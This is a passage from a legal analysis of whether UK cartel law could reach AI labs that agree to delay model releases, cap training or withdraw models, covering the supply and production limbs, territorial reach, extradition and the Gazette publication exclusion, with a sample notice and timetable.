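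**Narrow reading of criminal statutes.** English courts resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in favour of the accused. The principle applies only when a court still sees two reasonable meanings after considering a provision's wording, context and purpose, so it would give little help to an executive who had agreed to withhold a finished model. It could well decide a case about a training cap, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether weights are a "product" and whether capping their capability "limits production". An executive could fairly complain of learning the answer only at trial. Whelan made a similar complaint about the uncertainty of the old dishonesty test.

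A defendant could argue that nobody can limit the supply of a model that has not been built. Section 189 of the Enterprise Act 2002 refers to products that A and B would supply "at the same time", but its alternative test defeats any argument based on those words because it covers labs that their own agreement has kept out of the market. The Act contains a matching alternative for production, so the same reasoning applies to a cap on training.

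Section 189 uses the phrase "the product" for both companies, so the prosecutor has to identify something that both would have made or sold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models will differ, but so do the tanks that rival water tank manufacturers make. Nobody can describe a model in detail before it is designed, but a workable pact has to define what it restricts, and the prosecutor can use that definition. If the labs agree to release nothing that scores above a certain level on a set of tests, the product is a model that scores above that level.

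The prosecutor would find it harder to show that the pact would have made a difference. An arrangement limits supply only if it leaves supply lower than it would otherwise be. If labs promised that until Christmas they would not release a model a hundred times as capable as any in existence, they would limit nothing unless at least one of them had a prospect of building it by then. The argument that a pact cannot limit the supply of an unbuilt model is therefore strong when the model is remote or speculative, but weak when each lab has a training run under way and a planned launch date.

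**Harmless standards.** A literal reading would also cover harmless agreements. Suppose toy makers agreed to stop selling toys coated in a paint found to be poisonous. They would have agreed to prevent the supply of a product, with the same restriction on each of them, but nobody believes Parliament wanted to imprison them. A defence lawyer could use such cases to argue that the limbs cover agreements on how much competitors sell, not minimum standards for what they sell. The release-delay pact would then be a safety standard, because it keeps back only models that lack certain safeguards.

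The CMA's guidance gives this reading some support. It summarises both limbs as restrictions on "output", which suggests quantity, and describes hardcore cartels as having no "countervailing customer benefits". Neither expression appears in the statute, however. The prosecutor could reply that Parliament protected harmless agreements in other ways, by excluding those that the parties disclose properly and by letting prosecutors decide which cases deserve a trial. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that businesses such as toy makers know the disclosure rules. A court reluctant to convict would probably find the argument about harmless standards more persuasive than a close reading of the word "product".

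### Withholding a finished model

The release-delay pact gives the prosecutor the easiest case of the three working examples. A lab might finish a model that it could start selling in March, but agree with its rivals to wait until each of them can demonstrate certain safeguards, which they expect to take until September. Customers would then be unable to buy the model for six months, so the pact would have prevented supply in the ordinary sense of the word.

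The main objection is that the product could be defined as access to AI models in general. Customers can still buy as much of the lab's older model as they want, so sales of that product might rise throughout the delay. On that view, the labs have agreed on the quality of their service without limiting how much of it they supply. Customers might be worse off either way. The American consumers suing over the alleged slowdown complain that it reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

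A court would probably reject the objection, at least for a major new model. AI companies give such models their own names and often their own prices, and customers choose between old and new models. The pact would also treat the new model as separate, because the labs could not release it but could still sell everything else. The objection is stronger if the pact concerns a modest update to an existing service, such as a longer memory or faster replies.

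Making the restriction conditional does not help the executives much either, because a promise to release nothing until the safeguards are ready still prevents supply until then. Section 188 does not distinguish between a delay that ends on a fixed date and one that ends when a lab passes a test.

Some conditions restrict labs more than others. If each lab only has to prove that its own model is safe, and would have done the same work without the pact, the condition may never delay anything. Felstead discusses a stricter scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Under this scheme, a lab might have to stop because another lab's model failed a test, which is a much more obvious limit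 on what it can produce or sell.

In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend under American law, but that the labs' commitments would still work like a coordinated restraint. The same reasoning applies to the two limbs in section 188. If the executives have agreed on the scheme, it would have the same effect on supply even though an auditor gives the order to stop.

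### Capping or pausing training

A prosecutor could bring an agreement to limit training within section 188 in two ways, and the simpler is to treat it as an agreement to limit or prevent production. If a model's weights are a product, a lab produces them by training, so an agreement to pause training directly prevents production. The prosecutor would not need to prove anything about launches or customers.

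Many caps would be hard to describe as limits on production because they would restrict how capable a model is, not how many models a lab makes. Under Pachocki's proposal for common limits, a lab could presumably train as many models as it liked below the line. Similarly, car makers who agreed on a top speed could still build just as many cars. A prosecutor would say that models above the line are a distinct product and that the pact prevents anyone from producing them. The same reply applies to the release-delay pact, but it is less convincing here because the models do not exist yet, have no names or prices, and might never have become products. A complete pause on new training runs would be easier to describe as a limit on production than a capability cap would.

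Alternatively, the cap could count as a way of limiting supply later. Executives who agree to a cap usually have some idea of how it will affect their product plans. If the minutes of a meeting record that nobody wants more powerful models on sale before 2028, and that a cap on training is the easiest way to prevent that, the arrangements would prevent supply if they worked as intended. The supply limb would then apply whether or not the weights are a product.

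Different evidence could lead to a different conclusion. It might show that the labs were worried about what a model could do inside the lab, such as escape its controls or speed up research beyond what people can follow. It might also show that they expected to sell just as many new models as before, with the gains coming from better products built on existing systems. Then the effect on supply is doubtful and the labs did not seek it. Even so, a company whose business is training models will struggle to persuade a jury that it expected a training cap to make no difference to what it sold.

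The argument that the offence covers a cap on AI development is strong where documents link the cap to later releases. It is moderate for a general pause among companies that are all about to train their next commercial model. It is fairly weak for a distant cap on capability, or for a cap on computing power that leaves labs to decide what to build. In those cases, an executive would have a good chance of persuading a court that the agreement restrained only technical development.

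### How competition authorities have treated restraints on innovation

Two car industry cases show how regulators classify agreements to hold back improvements. Both are civil cases against companies and trade bodies, so neither interprets section 188, but they help distinguish limiting the quantity of products from limiting their quality.

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission decided that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken EU competition law by restricting competition on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, the companies coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also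 shared their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. The conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €372 million. Daimler avoided a fine of around €727 million because it had full immunity under the leniency programme. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*, a commentary on the decision, explains that this was the first time the Commission had fined companies for collusion that related solely to technical development. The Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent for that reason. BMW still complained that the Commission had entered new legal territory while applying its normal guidelines on fines.

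The comparison with AI is fairly close. The car makers agreed not to compete above a certain level of performance, which is roughly what labs would do if they adopted a common limit on capability. The car makers could still sell as many cars as they liked. The Commission applied Article 101(1)(b) of the EU treaty, which, much like section 2(2)(b), lists limits on both production and technical development. It relied on technical development and regarded the case as novel, although agreements to limit production are among the oldest kinds of cartel. A defence lawyer could reasonably question whether a British jury should treat a similar agreement among AI labs as a limit on production.

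This argument has limits, because the Commission did not need to decide whether the agreement also restricted production, and the companies settled. Wolters Kluwer contrasts the case with output limitation, but the Commission, in its own press release (republished by the transatlantic business group EACCNY), contrasts it only with price fixing, market sharing and customer allocation. The companies also had not agreed to keep any finished car off the market. The decision therefore helps an executive who agreed to cap the capability of future models much more than one who agreed not to release a model that was ready for sale.

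The Commission's competition department also explained why it would not pursue other cooperation between the car makers. It accepted jointly prepared quality requirements for parts because they were minimums and each company could still demand more. It accepted a decision to focus joint work on one type of cleaning system because the companies could still develop others and bring them to market. It did not object to a common position on future legislation, as long as the companies did not use it to coordinate what they did in the market. AI companies that agree on common test methods, or jointly ask a government to limit the speed of development, would be in a similar position. Labs that agree to stay below a ceiling give up the freedom to go further, which was the department's reason for accepting the quality requirements and the joint work on cleaning systems.

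In the second case, which is British, the CMA announced fines in April 2025 totalling £77,688,917 for ten car manufacturers and two trade associations over the recycling of old vehicles. Mercedes-Benz also took part but paid nothing because it had reported the conduct. The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* describes two agreements. Under one, manufacturers would not advertise that a car was more recyclable than the legal minimum of 85 per cent, even when it was. A document known as the "ELV Charta" recorded their aim to "avoid a competitive race". Under the other, several manufacturers refused to pay companies for recycling their customers' scrap cars.

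The CMA said that such conduct could weaken the incentive to invest in greener technology, but it did not describe the case as a limit on technical development. The advertising agreement restricted what manufacturers told customers about their cars, not how recyclable they could make them. The decision therefore does not prove that the CMA regards slower innovation as reduced output.

The case does illustrate how much serious cartel conduct section 188 may leave out. An agreement about advertising does not by itself limit the supply of cars. The agreement not to pay recyclers fixed a price that the manufacturers paid as buyers, whereas the price-fixing part of section 188 concerns the price at which A supplies something. The 1998 Act expressly covers "purchase or selling prices". A court that compared the two Acts would find several places where Parliament made the crime narrower than the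 civil ban, so the absence of "technical development" from section 188 would look less like an accident.

### The working examples, and a model already on sale

The test-sharing pact falls outside both limbs unless the labs also agree that nobody should release a model if tests produce certain results. The exchange would then be part of a release-delay pact.

An agreement about a model already on sale is the clearest case for the supply limb. If two labs agree to withdraw their most capable models because criminals have been using them, customers lose a service they had the day before. The point about unbuilt models does not apply, and it is easy to identify what each lab was selling. Labs that agreed to cap the number of customers, or the amount each could use, would also limit supply, through something very like the quotas of a traditional cartel. So would labs that agreed to offer a model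 only to approved organisations, since everyone else would have to go without. The executives' only remaining argument on this element would be the one from harmless standards, which might be quite persuasive if the labs had withdrawn a model that had proved dangerous.

The table assumes that the pact restricts both companies at the same level of the supply chain and has the necessary connection with the UK.

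| Agreement | Supply limb | Production limb |
|---|---|---|
| Test-sharing pact | No, because each lab can still sell what it likes | No, because each lab can still train what it likes |
| Release-delay pact | Probably yes for a finished or nearly finished model; less certain for a minor update or a genuine minimum safety standard | Probably no, because the labs can still make the model |
| Training-limit pact | Possibly, if the parties meant the cap to keep later models from customers; doubtful if their concern was with what happens inside the lab | Possibly, if the weights are a product; more likely for a complete pause than for a cap on capability or computing power |
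| Withdrawal or rationing of a model already on sale | Almost certainly yes | Probably no, because the labs have already made the model |

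## When does the offence reach a pact made mostly by American companies?

The cartel offence can reach American executives of American companies if their pact would restrict what at least two companies supply or produce in the UK. If they made the pact abroad, a prosecutor must also show that someone carried out at least part of it in the UK. Section 188 has no exemption for foreign nationals or foreign companies.

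### The two geographic tests

The first test is whether the pact restricts supply or production "in the United Kingdom", which section 188 requires for both A and B. A pact that restricts only what companies sell or make in other countries is outside the offence, even if the executives agreed it in the UK.

The offence applies only if both companies have a connection with the UK. Under section 189 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the production limb covers one company's work in the UK only if the other produces the same product there too, or would if the pact did not stop it. The supply limb has an equivalent rule. The production limb therefore does not cover a cap that binds one lab training models in Britain and another that would only ever train in America.

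If five labs make a pact, only two of them need to meet the test. Section 188 does not require the accused to work for either of those two. Read literally, it would cover the head of a lab that does no business in Britain, if they joined the pact, although a prosecutor would have more obvious people to charge.

A lab cannot avoid the test by doing its British work through a subsidiary. A parent company and a subsidiary it controls can form a single undertaking, according to government notes published by the UK Parliament. Google and Google DeepMind would presumably count as one undertaking.

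The second test, in section 190(3), bars proceedings over "an agreement outside the United Kingdom" unless someone has implemented the agreement in the UK, in whole or in part. Because this limits prosecution and is not part of the definition of the crime, executives who agree in California to restrict British sales may commit the offence at once, but nobody can prosecute them until someone implements at least part of the agreement in the UK. The subsection does not specify who must implement it, so the executives of every lab in the pact could face prosecution if one lab's London office does.

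The Legal 500 gives the impression that every prosecution requires implementation in the UK, but the condition applies only to agreements made elsewhere.

The government's notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* suggest that the condition is easy to meet. Under them, there must be "some subsequent action" in the UK to further the agreement, but an instruction sent into the country by telephone or email might be enough. But the notes are not law, and a defence lawyer could argue that an email nobody acts on does not implement the agreement.

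| Pact | Would it restrict supply or production in the UK? | Could a prosecutor bring a case? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap agreed in San Francisco, affecting only American data centres | Not production; possibly supply, if the parties meant to keep later models from UK customers | Probably not, unless someone also acts on it in the UK |
| The same cap, applied to teams in London | Possibly production, if at least two labs produce models in the UK; possibly supply | Yes, if the restriction is proved, because the London teams carry out the cap |
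| Delay to a worldwide release, agreed in San Francisco | Yes, if at least two labs would otherwise have released in the UK | Uncertain if the labs simply do nothing; probably yes if UK staff act on the delay |
| The same delay, agreed in London but never carried out | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, because no implementation is needed |

### A training cap agreed in San Francisco

Suppose the heads of several labs meet in San Francisco and agree to cap the computing power they use for training in American data centres. The cap would not limit production in the UK, but it could limit supply there, because a lab can train a model in Oregon and sell it in Leeds. The prosecutor would face the general difficulty of treating a training cap as a limit on supply, and would also have to show that the parties meant the cap to keep later models from customers in the UK as well as in the US.

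Even then, the second test would probably prevent a prosecution. The labs implement the cap by using fewer chips in America. British customers may feel the result a year later, but an effect in the UK is not implementation there. The answer could change if a London office helped implement the cap, for example if a lab emailed its British sales staff to withdraw a model they had promised customers for the spring.

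The cap might also bind teams in London, where Google DeepMind is based and other labs have offices. A research manager there who cancelled a training run to comply would have implemented part of the agreement in the UK, so the second test would be met.

The first test is harder, because it is unclear where a lab produces a model. Researchers in London may write the code and start the run on chips in Iowa. A defence lawyer would compare the lab to a London fashion house that has its shirts sewn in Portugal, and say that nobody would describe those shirts as produced in London. The prosecutor would reply that the researchers do most of the skilled work and that the chips could be anywhere. No court appears to have considered the question. The defence has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of "production", at least when none of the chips are in Britain. Even if the prosecutor won this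 point, the case would still need a second lab with production in the UK, and an office that handles only sales or policy would not count.

The prosecutor could avoid this problem by relying on different facts for each test. Section 190(3) requires only that someone has implemented part of the agreement in the UK, and that part does not have to be the one that restricts British supply. If the labs agreed the cap to keep more powerful models off the market worldwide, the lost sales to British customers could satisfy the supply test and the London researchers' compliance could satisfy section 190(3), even if every chip were in America.

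London staff who know about the pact may commit the offence themselves, because it also covers agreeing to implement arrangements. If two London managers learn what their chief executive agreed in San Francisco and agree between themselves to apply it, they have arguably made a new agreement inside the UK, and section 190(3) would not protect them.

### A delayed worldwide release

An agreed delay to a worldwide release meets the first test much more easily, provided at least two of the labs would otherwise have released their models in the UK during the delay. A lab may not launch everywhere at once, and if it had already planned its UK release for October, a pact to release nothing before September would not delay that release. The labs could also exclude the UK from the pact and release there on schedule, though that would defeat most of the safety purpose.

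A lab might argue that it supplies an online service in America, where its servers are. A court would probably reject this argument, because the customer buys and uses the service in Britain, and because any online cartel could otherwise escape the offence by moving its servers.

A more serious question is whether withholding a product counts as implementing an agreement. The best-known authority on implementation is a civil case from 1988, *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities*, usually called *Wood Pulp*. Producers outside the European Community had fixed prices for customers inside it. The European Court of Justice held that the decisive factor was where they implemented the agreement, because companies could easily evade the law if it depended on where the agreement was made. But those producers had sold pulp within the common market, whereas labs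 that withhold a model don't sell it in Britain. A defence lawyer would also point out that the government's notes refer to an "action" in Britain.

The prosecutor would answer that not selling is the only way to carry out an agreement not to sell, and that the labs do this in every country where they would have sold. That is logical, but it would mean that every foreign agreement to keep a product out of Britain counted as implemented there as soon as the planned launch date passed. Section 190(3) would then offer almost no protection in such cases. A court could accept or reject the prosecutor's argument, but the executive has a slight advantage because real doubt about the scope of an offence favours the accused.

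Labs with British offices may rarely be able to use pure inaction as a defence. Someone will probably tell the London sales team about the delay, renegotiate a British customer's contract or rewrite the UK launch plan, and any of these might be enough to defeat that defence. The defence is more realistic for executives whose companies all serve the UK entirely from abroad.

### A pact made in London but never carried out

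If the executives agree the same delay in London, the second test does not apply, but the first still does. An agreement that concerned only American data centres, and was not meant to affect British customers, would not be a crime just because the executives met in London. If the agreement is an offence, dropping the plan later would not undo it. Mondaq's *The Cartel Offence under the Enterprise Act 2002* (2003), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith, compares the offence to conspiracy, where abandoning an agreement does not remove liability for having made it.

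The main uncertainty is whether the executives reached an agreement in London. They might settle the principle there and the capability threshold in California three weeks later. If the London meeting left important terms open, they probably made the agreement in California, and the prosecutor would need to show that it was implemented in the UK. If they settled everything in London except the signatures, signing later is unlikely to help them.

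Failed talks carry a small risk too. While the 2002 Act was before Parliament, a minister, Lord McIntosh of Haringey, told the House of Lords that the general law on conspiracy and attempts would apply automatically to the new offence, according to the official record, Hansard's *HL Deb 22 July 2002 vol 638 cc132-80* (2002). Executives whose London talks collapsed just short of a deal could in theory be charged with attempting to commit the offence, though a prosecutor seems very unlikely to bring that charge over a discussion of AI safety.

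### Agreements made on a video call

Section 190(3) does not define where people make an agreement if they are in different countries, but contract law has a rule for this. In *Entores v Miles Far East* (1955), a case about telex messages, the Court of Appeal held that parties who communicate instantly make their contract where the acceptance is received. Under that rule, if an executive in London proposed a pact by video and one in San Francisco accepted, they would have made it in London. If the roles were reversed, they would have made it in San Francisco.

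It would be odd for a criminal case to depend on who spoke last, which may be impossible to tell on a call between five people. Criminal courts have been more flexible about crimes that cross borders. In *R v Smith (No 4)* (2004), a fraud case, the Court of Appeal held that English courts can try a crime if a substantial part of it took place in England. A judge who took that approach to section 190(3) would probably treat an agreement reached on a call as made in the UK if a leading participant was in London. The outcome would be much less clear if four of the five were in California and the fifth had joined while waiting for a flight at Heathrow. Executives relying on section 190(3) would be wise to assume that they lose its protection if anyone joins from Britain.

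### The wider reach of the civil ban

The Chapter I prohibition used to have a similar territorial limit, since it applied only to agreements that companies implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. Section 119 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* removed that limit on 1 January 2025 for agreements made after that date. The civil ban now also covers agreements that companies carry out entirely abroad, if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. According to notes published by the UK Parliament, the change protects British businesses and consumers wherever the conduct takes place, but agreements with more limited effects in the UK remain outside the ban.

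For a release delay, the companies would therefore gain little from arguing that withholding a model is not implementation. If British customers have to wait six months for a major new model, the effect is probably immediate, substantial and foreseeable. The training cap agreed in San Francisco is a less certain case, because its effect on Britain might be substantial and foreseeable but take a year or more to arrive, and the companies would dispute that it was "immediate".

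Section 190(3) has no such effects test. The CMA could therefore fine companies over some foreign pacts without being able to prosecute their executives. A defence lawyer might also use the 2024 change to argue for a narrow reading of section 190(3). If "implemented" already covered any agreement that left British customers without a product, Parliament would have had less reason to add a separate effects test. This argument has some force, though an amendment to one Act is an uncertain guide to what Parliament meant in a different Act 22 years earlier.

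The civil changes could still help a criminal investigation. According to The Legal 500, the CMA can now demand documents from anyone abroad whose activities it is investigating under the civil rules, even if they have no connection with the UK. Mondaq notes that investigators may use documents from a civil investigation in a criminal one.

### Extraditing an executive from the United States

Police could arrest an executive who lives in Britain or travels there. If the executive stays in the United States, the UK would have to request extradition. According to the government's notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the law of the other country governs requests made by the UK, so American law and the extradition treaty the two countries signed in 2003 would apply. The cartel offence once had its own extradition section, but it concerned sending people from the UK to other countries, and the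 current text of the Act shows that Parliament repealed it from 1 January 2004.

To extradite the executive from the US, the UK would need an arrest warrant and enough evidence to give a reasonable basis for believing that the executive had committed the offence. An American judge would hold a hearing and decide whether the request met the legal requirements. The US Secretary of State would make the final decision, and might well refuse if the American government had encouraged the pact.

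The conduct must also be a crime in both countries, punishable by at least a year in prison. The penalties are high enough, since the cartel offence carries up to five years and the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, carries up to ten for individuals. The executive would argue that American prosecutors reserve criminal charges for conduct such as secret price-fixing, and that a publicly announced safety pact is at most a civil matter. If American law exempted the pact from antitrust rules, the request would probably fail.

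This requirement mattered when the United States sought to extradite Ian Norris, a British businessman, from the UK for price-fixing. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2008), a case summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, the House of Lords held in 2008 that price-fixing had not been a crime in the UK before section 188 came into force unless it involved an aggravating feature such as fraud or intimidation. Richmond (2008) pointed out in *Going stateside* that the United States could still obtain extradition over earlier cartels if it alleged an aggravating feature, such as dishonesty. The United States obtained Norris's extradition in 2010 on charges of obstructing justice.

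No one appears to have been extradited from the United States to face the UK cartel offence. The American plea bargain behind the marine hose convictions, which Ashurst describes, depended on American prosecutors having their own case. That route would not be available against executives whom American prosecutors had chosen not to prosecute.

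## Does telling customers or publishing the pact in advance prevent an offence?

Disclosure prevents an offence if the executives make it part of the pact and use one of the two methods that the Enterprise Act 2002 recognises. They can agree that customers will receive details of the pact before they buy, or that a notice will appear in an official journal before the pact takes effect. Nobody who joins such a pact commits the cartel offence, even if it keeps new models off the British market for a year. Other publicity does not count, however many people see it.

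Under section 188A, either step can prevent an offence. Subsection (1)(a) covers a pact that would affect the supply of a product or service in the UK. It applies if customers are due to receive "relevant information" about the pact before they enter into agreements for the supply of that product or service. Subsection (1)(c) covers any pact, provided the relevant information is due to be published before anyone implements it, in a form that a minister has specified by order. Subsection (1)(b) deals only with bid-rigging, and a separate exclusion covers agreements to comply with a legal requirement.

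### What the parties have to disclose

Under section 188A(2), relevant information consists of:

- the names of the undertakings to which the arrangements relate
- a description of the arrangements that is "sufficient to show why they are or might be" of the kind that section 188(1) covers
- the products or services to which they relate.

Ministers can add to this list by order, but they chose not to, according to the UK government's *Competition Regime* (2013), a consultation paper on how publication should work. The parties do not have to release the whole agreement. When the government announced the reform in 2012, it said that other elements of the arrangements could remain confidential, so AI labs could withhold their security measures and details of individual models.

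Companies are most likely to get the description wrong, because they will want it to sound harmless. "A shared commitment to responsible deployment", for example, would not tell readers that rivals had agreed not to sell their best models. The labs have to state the restriction plainly enough for a reader to see why section 188 is relevant. They can do this without confessing to a crime, since the words "might be" allow them to say that they think the pact is lawful.

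### Disclosure as part of the agreement

Both exclusions depend on what would happen "under the arrangements", so the parties must agree on disclosure as well as on the restriction. If two chief executives agree to hold back their next models until the autumn, and one privately intends to announce the agreement, neither exclusion applies because disclosure is not part of what they agreed. That intention might still support one of the defences.

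They could not fix this by placing a notice a month later, which would at best protect a new agreement. The Gazette's *What is this notice?*, a guide to notices in the official journals, is misleading when it describes arrangements that would normally be a cartel offence but "cease to be so on publication". An agreement that included publication was never an offence, and a notice does not undo an offence already committed.

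The same wording protects executives whose plans to disclose an arrangement fail. The UK government recognised in 2012 that an individual who had envisaged disclosure would not be guilty merely because the disclosure never happened. Similarly, under its prosecution guidance, the CMA looks at how people intended the arrangements to operate when they agreed to them, and treats genuine steps towards disclosure as relevant evidence even if those steps did not succeed.

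If the labs sign a publication clause and a junior lawyer forgets to send the notice, the executives still have a good claim to the exclusion. Their claim would be much weaker if they noticed the mistake in March and carried on until September without correcting it. A prosecutor could then argue that they had made a fresh agreement to continue in secret, or had never meant the clause seriously.

### One advertisement in a Gazette

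*The Enterprise Act 2002 (Publishing of Relevant Information under section 188A) Order* (2014), statutory instrument 2014/535, reproduced by vLex, specifies how to publish the relevant information. It came into force on 1 April 2014. The parties must advertise the information once in the London Gazette, the Edinburgh Gazette or the Belfast Gazette, which are official journals of public notices.

A press conference, a blog post or an open letter from every chief executive in the industry does not count as publication in this sense. If Amodei's essay or OpenAI's post of 30 November had announced a pact, it would not have met the test, even though it would have reached far more people than a Gazette notice.

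The government chose the Gazettes because a company could bury the information several pages deep on its own website and the CMA could not monitor every business's site, according to the 2013 consultation paper. The UK government's *Competition Regime* (2014), which sets out the final decision, reports that seven organisations commented on the proposal and three were unconvinced. Critics raised confidentiality, cost and the risk of delaying urgent deals, and some wanted companies to be allowed to notify the CMA directly. The government replied that a private message to the regulator would not inform customers.

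This reasoning suits a joint venture between two obscure manufacturers better than a widely publicised pact. Still, it gives executives a rule that is cheap and easy to follow. In 2013 the government estimated that a notice would cost between £165 and £225.

### Telling the customers of an AI service

Customer notification is hard to apply to AI services, even for companies that already email their users. Section 188A requires customers to have the information before they "enter into agreements" for the affected product or service, and many of an AI company's customers already have agreements.

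A customer might buy a year's subscription in January that gives her access to whatever models the lab releases. If the labs agree a release-delay pact in February, the lab can tell her about it only after she has subscribed. A defence lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only future customer agreements, so telling her before she renews is enough. The prosecutor would answer that she is exactly the kind of customer the pact affects. It is also unclear whether an automatic monthly renewal is a new agreement. A lab could reduce the doubt by showing subscribers the details of the pact and then asking them to accept new terms.

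People who use a free service may not be "customers". They usually accept terms of use, which looks like an agreement for supply, but they pay nothing and the lab may not know who they are. The safest course would be to show the information on screen before anyone starts using the service.

Large business customers are much easier to inform. When a bank is negotiating a two-year contract, the lab can send a page about the pact with the draft and keep proof that it did. A bank already halfway through its contract is in the same position as the subscriber.

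Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company or another reseller. The reseller is then the lab's customer, and the business is the reseller's. Section 188A does not specify which of them must have the information. Both would be buying an affected service, so it would be safer for the pact to require resellers to pass the information on.

A model that the labs never release has no customers to notify. A court would probably reject an executive's argument that the exclusion then applies automatically because no customer would go uninformed. The UK government recognised in 2012 that some arrangements are meant to prevent supply altogether, "so that no customers would be contemplated", and this was one of its reasons for offering publication as an alternative.

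If labs agree to delay a model, they could arrange to tell customers about the pact only when the model goes on sale, since customers will not agree to buy it before then. The customer notification exclusion, unlike the publication exclusion, does not require disclosure before the pact is implemented. Read literally, it might therefore cover a pact that nobody outside the labs hears about until the delay ends. But customers who bought an older model during the delay would have had no warning, and a judge might well decide that the pact had affected the supply of that model too. Relying on this reading would be unwise when a Gazette notice costs so little.

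The contents of the message matter as well as its timing. The CMA says that a general disclaimer that agreements may contain price-fixing or market-sharing provisions would not satisfy the exclusion. A line in a lab's terms of use such as "cooperation with other developers may affect availability" would surely fail too, because it names no companies and describes no restriction.

The CMA says that inadvertently missing a minority of customers when notifying them can still be consistent with a genuine intention to notify. A lab could point to that example if its emails bounced for 2 per cent of its subscribers, but not if it had never planned to tell its business customers.

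### Agreements that restrict only production

Telling customers can prevent an offence only if the pact would affect supply in the UK. If labs capped training inside their British research centres but expected to sell as many models as before, the only possible charge would be under the production limb, and telling customers would not rule it out. The executives could argue that the cap did affect supply, since "affect" is wider than "limit", but that argument would help the prosecutor bring a second charge under the supply limb.

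The publication exclusion avoids this difficulty because it applies in any case. The executives can use a Gazette notice without first deciding whether their pact falls under the supply limb, the production limb or both. Publication is therefore the better choice for the training-limit pact, whose classification is so uncertain.

### A notice for the release-delay pact

There is no official form for a notice. The CMA's *Cartel Offence Prosecution Guidance Summary of responses to the consultation* (2014) reports that respondents asked for a sample, but the CMA did not supply one and replied that the exclusions were clear. Three imaginary labs might word a notice like this.

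| Part of the notice | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Names | Lab One Ltd, Lab Two Inc. and Lab Three LLC, with all companies in their groups that develop or sell AI models |
| Nature of the arrangements | Each company has agreed with the others not to supply a covered model in the United Kingdom until an independent evaluator confirms that it has the safeguards in the companies' joint standard. This may delay or prevent the supply of models that the companies would otherwise have released. The arrangements might therefore be of the kind to which section 188(1) of the Enterprise Act 2002 applies. |
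| Products and services | Covered models are general-purpose AI models that score above 70 per cent on the test named in the joint standard. The arrangements also relate to chat subscriptions and programming interfaces that give access to those models. |
| Start and end | The restrictions begin on the day after this notice appears and end on 31 December 2027. |

Section 188A does not require the last row, but it helps to prove that publication was meant to come first. The sentence about section 188(1) is also optional, and some companies would be very reluctant to print it, partly because claimants might quote it in a civil case. But including it makes it very hard for a prosecutor to argue that the description was too vague.

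The order of events is as important as the wording. A safe timetable might run like this:

- **11 January 2027.** Lawyers circulate a draft that already contains the publication clause. Nobody commits to anything, and each lab keeps to its own launch plans.
- **1 February.** The three chief executives sign. The agreement requires Lab One to place the notice and leaves every lab free to release any model until the day after it appears.
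- **2 February.** Lab One submits the notice.
- **16 February.** The notice appears in the London Gazette.
- **17 February.** The restrictions begin.
- **8 March.** Lab Two holds back a model that it had planned to launch that day, which is the first actual restraint.

The restrictions start when the notice appears rather than on a fixed date, because the labs do not control when the Gazette publishes it. The Gazette's *Terms and Conditions Relating to Submission of Notices*, printed in February 2016, give the publisher sole discretion over whether to accept a notice and when to publish it. The publisher can check the advertiser's identity and refuse a notice that may not meet the legal requirements. The advertiser alone is responsible for the content, so acceptance would not prove that the description was good enough.

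The labs should complete the paperwork for publishing the pact before anyone signs it. According to The Gazette's *Notice codes for all Gazette notices*, an organisation that registers to place notices must choose a business type, which determines the categories of notice it can place.

### What can go wrong

For the two weeks in February between signing and publication, the labs have agreed that certain models are too risky to release without safeguards, yet each remains free to release one. If Lab Two had planned to do so on 8 February, it would be tempted to wait. A prosecutor could treat the delay as the first act of implementation, and as evidence that the labs had really agreed to start at once and that the publication clause was a sham.

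The CMA's examples of genuine but imperfect attempts to publish in advance include a company inadvertently selling a limited number of products shortly before publication, but deliberately holding back a major model is hard to describe as inadvertent. Lab Two could still postpone the launch for its own reasons, but it would want a record showing that it decided independently of the pact.

Even the safest dates in the timetable would also be useless if the executives had already made their agreement. If they had agreed to the delay in December and the lawyers had added the publication clause in January, the December agreement would have had no exclusion. The executives would need to discuss publication from their first serious conversation.

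Labs might want to keep the threshold secret, perhaps because publishing a test for dangerous abilities would help people misuse those abilities. They can probably withhold the exact score, but they still have to identify the products, and "certain advanced models" would not tell readers which ones the pact covers. Describing the models by ability, such as those that can find and exploit software flaws without human help, would be safer.

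Some respondents told the CMA that disclosure could create a new breach of competition law by making competitively sensitive information public. A notice with too much detail, such as each lab's planned launch dates, would carry this risk, and section 188A does not require those dates.

Changing limits are a particular problem in AI, where OpenAI has spoken of "evolving limits" and a threshold chosen in February may be out of date by June. If the original pact contains a formula for raising the threshold and the notice describes it, a rise under that formula just carries out the original pact. If the executives meet in June and choose a stricter threshold, they have probably made a new agreement that needs its own notice. A new notice for each change would cost very little, but the change would have to wait until the notice appeared.

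The labs would also need a new notice if another company joined later. Suppose Lab Four signs in May. The February notice does not name it, so the executives of all four labs would be making an agreement that covers an undisclosed company. They should agree to publish a second notice and to leave Lab Four unrestricted until that notice appears. The original three-lab agreement would keep its protection in the meantime.

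A notice protects only the arrangements it describes. If the same executives also agreed privately not to cut the price of their older models during the delay, publishing the release-delay pact would not protect them over the price agreement. Publication might even lead investigators to that agreement.

### Who has to prove an exclusion, and whether anyone has used one

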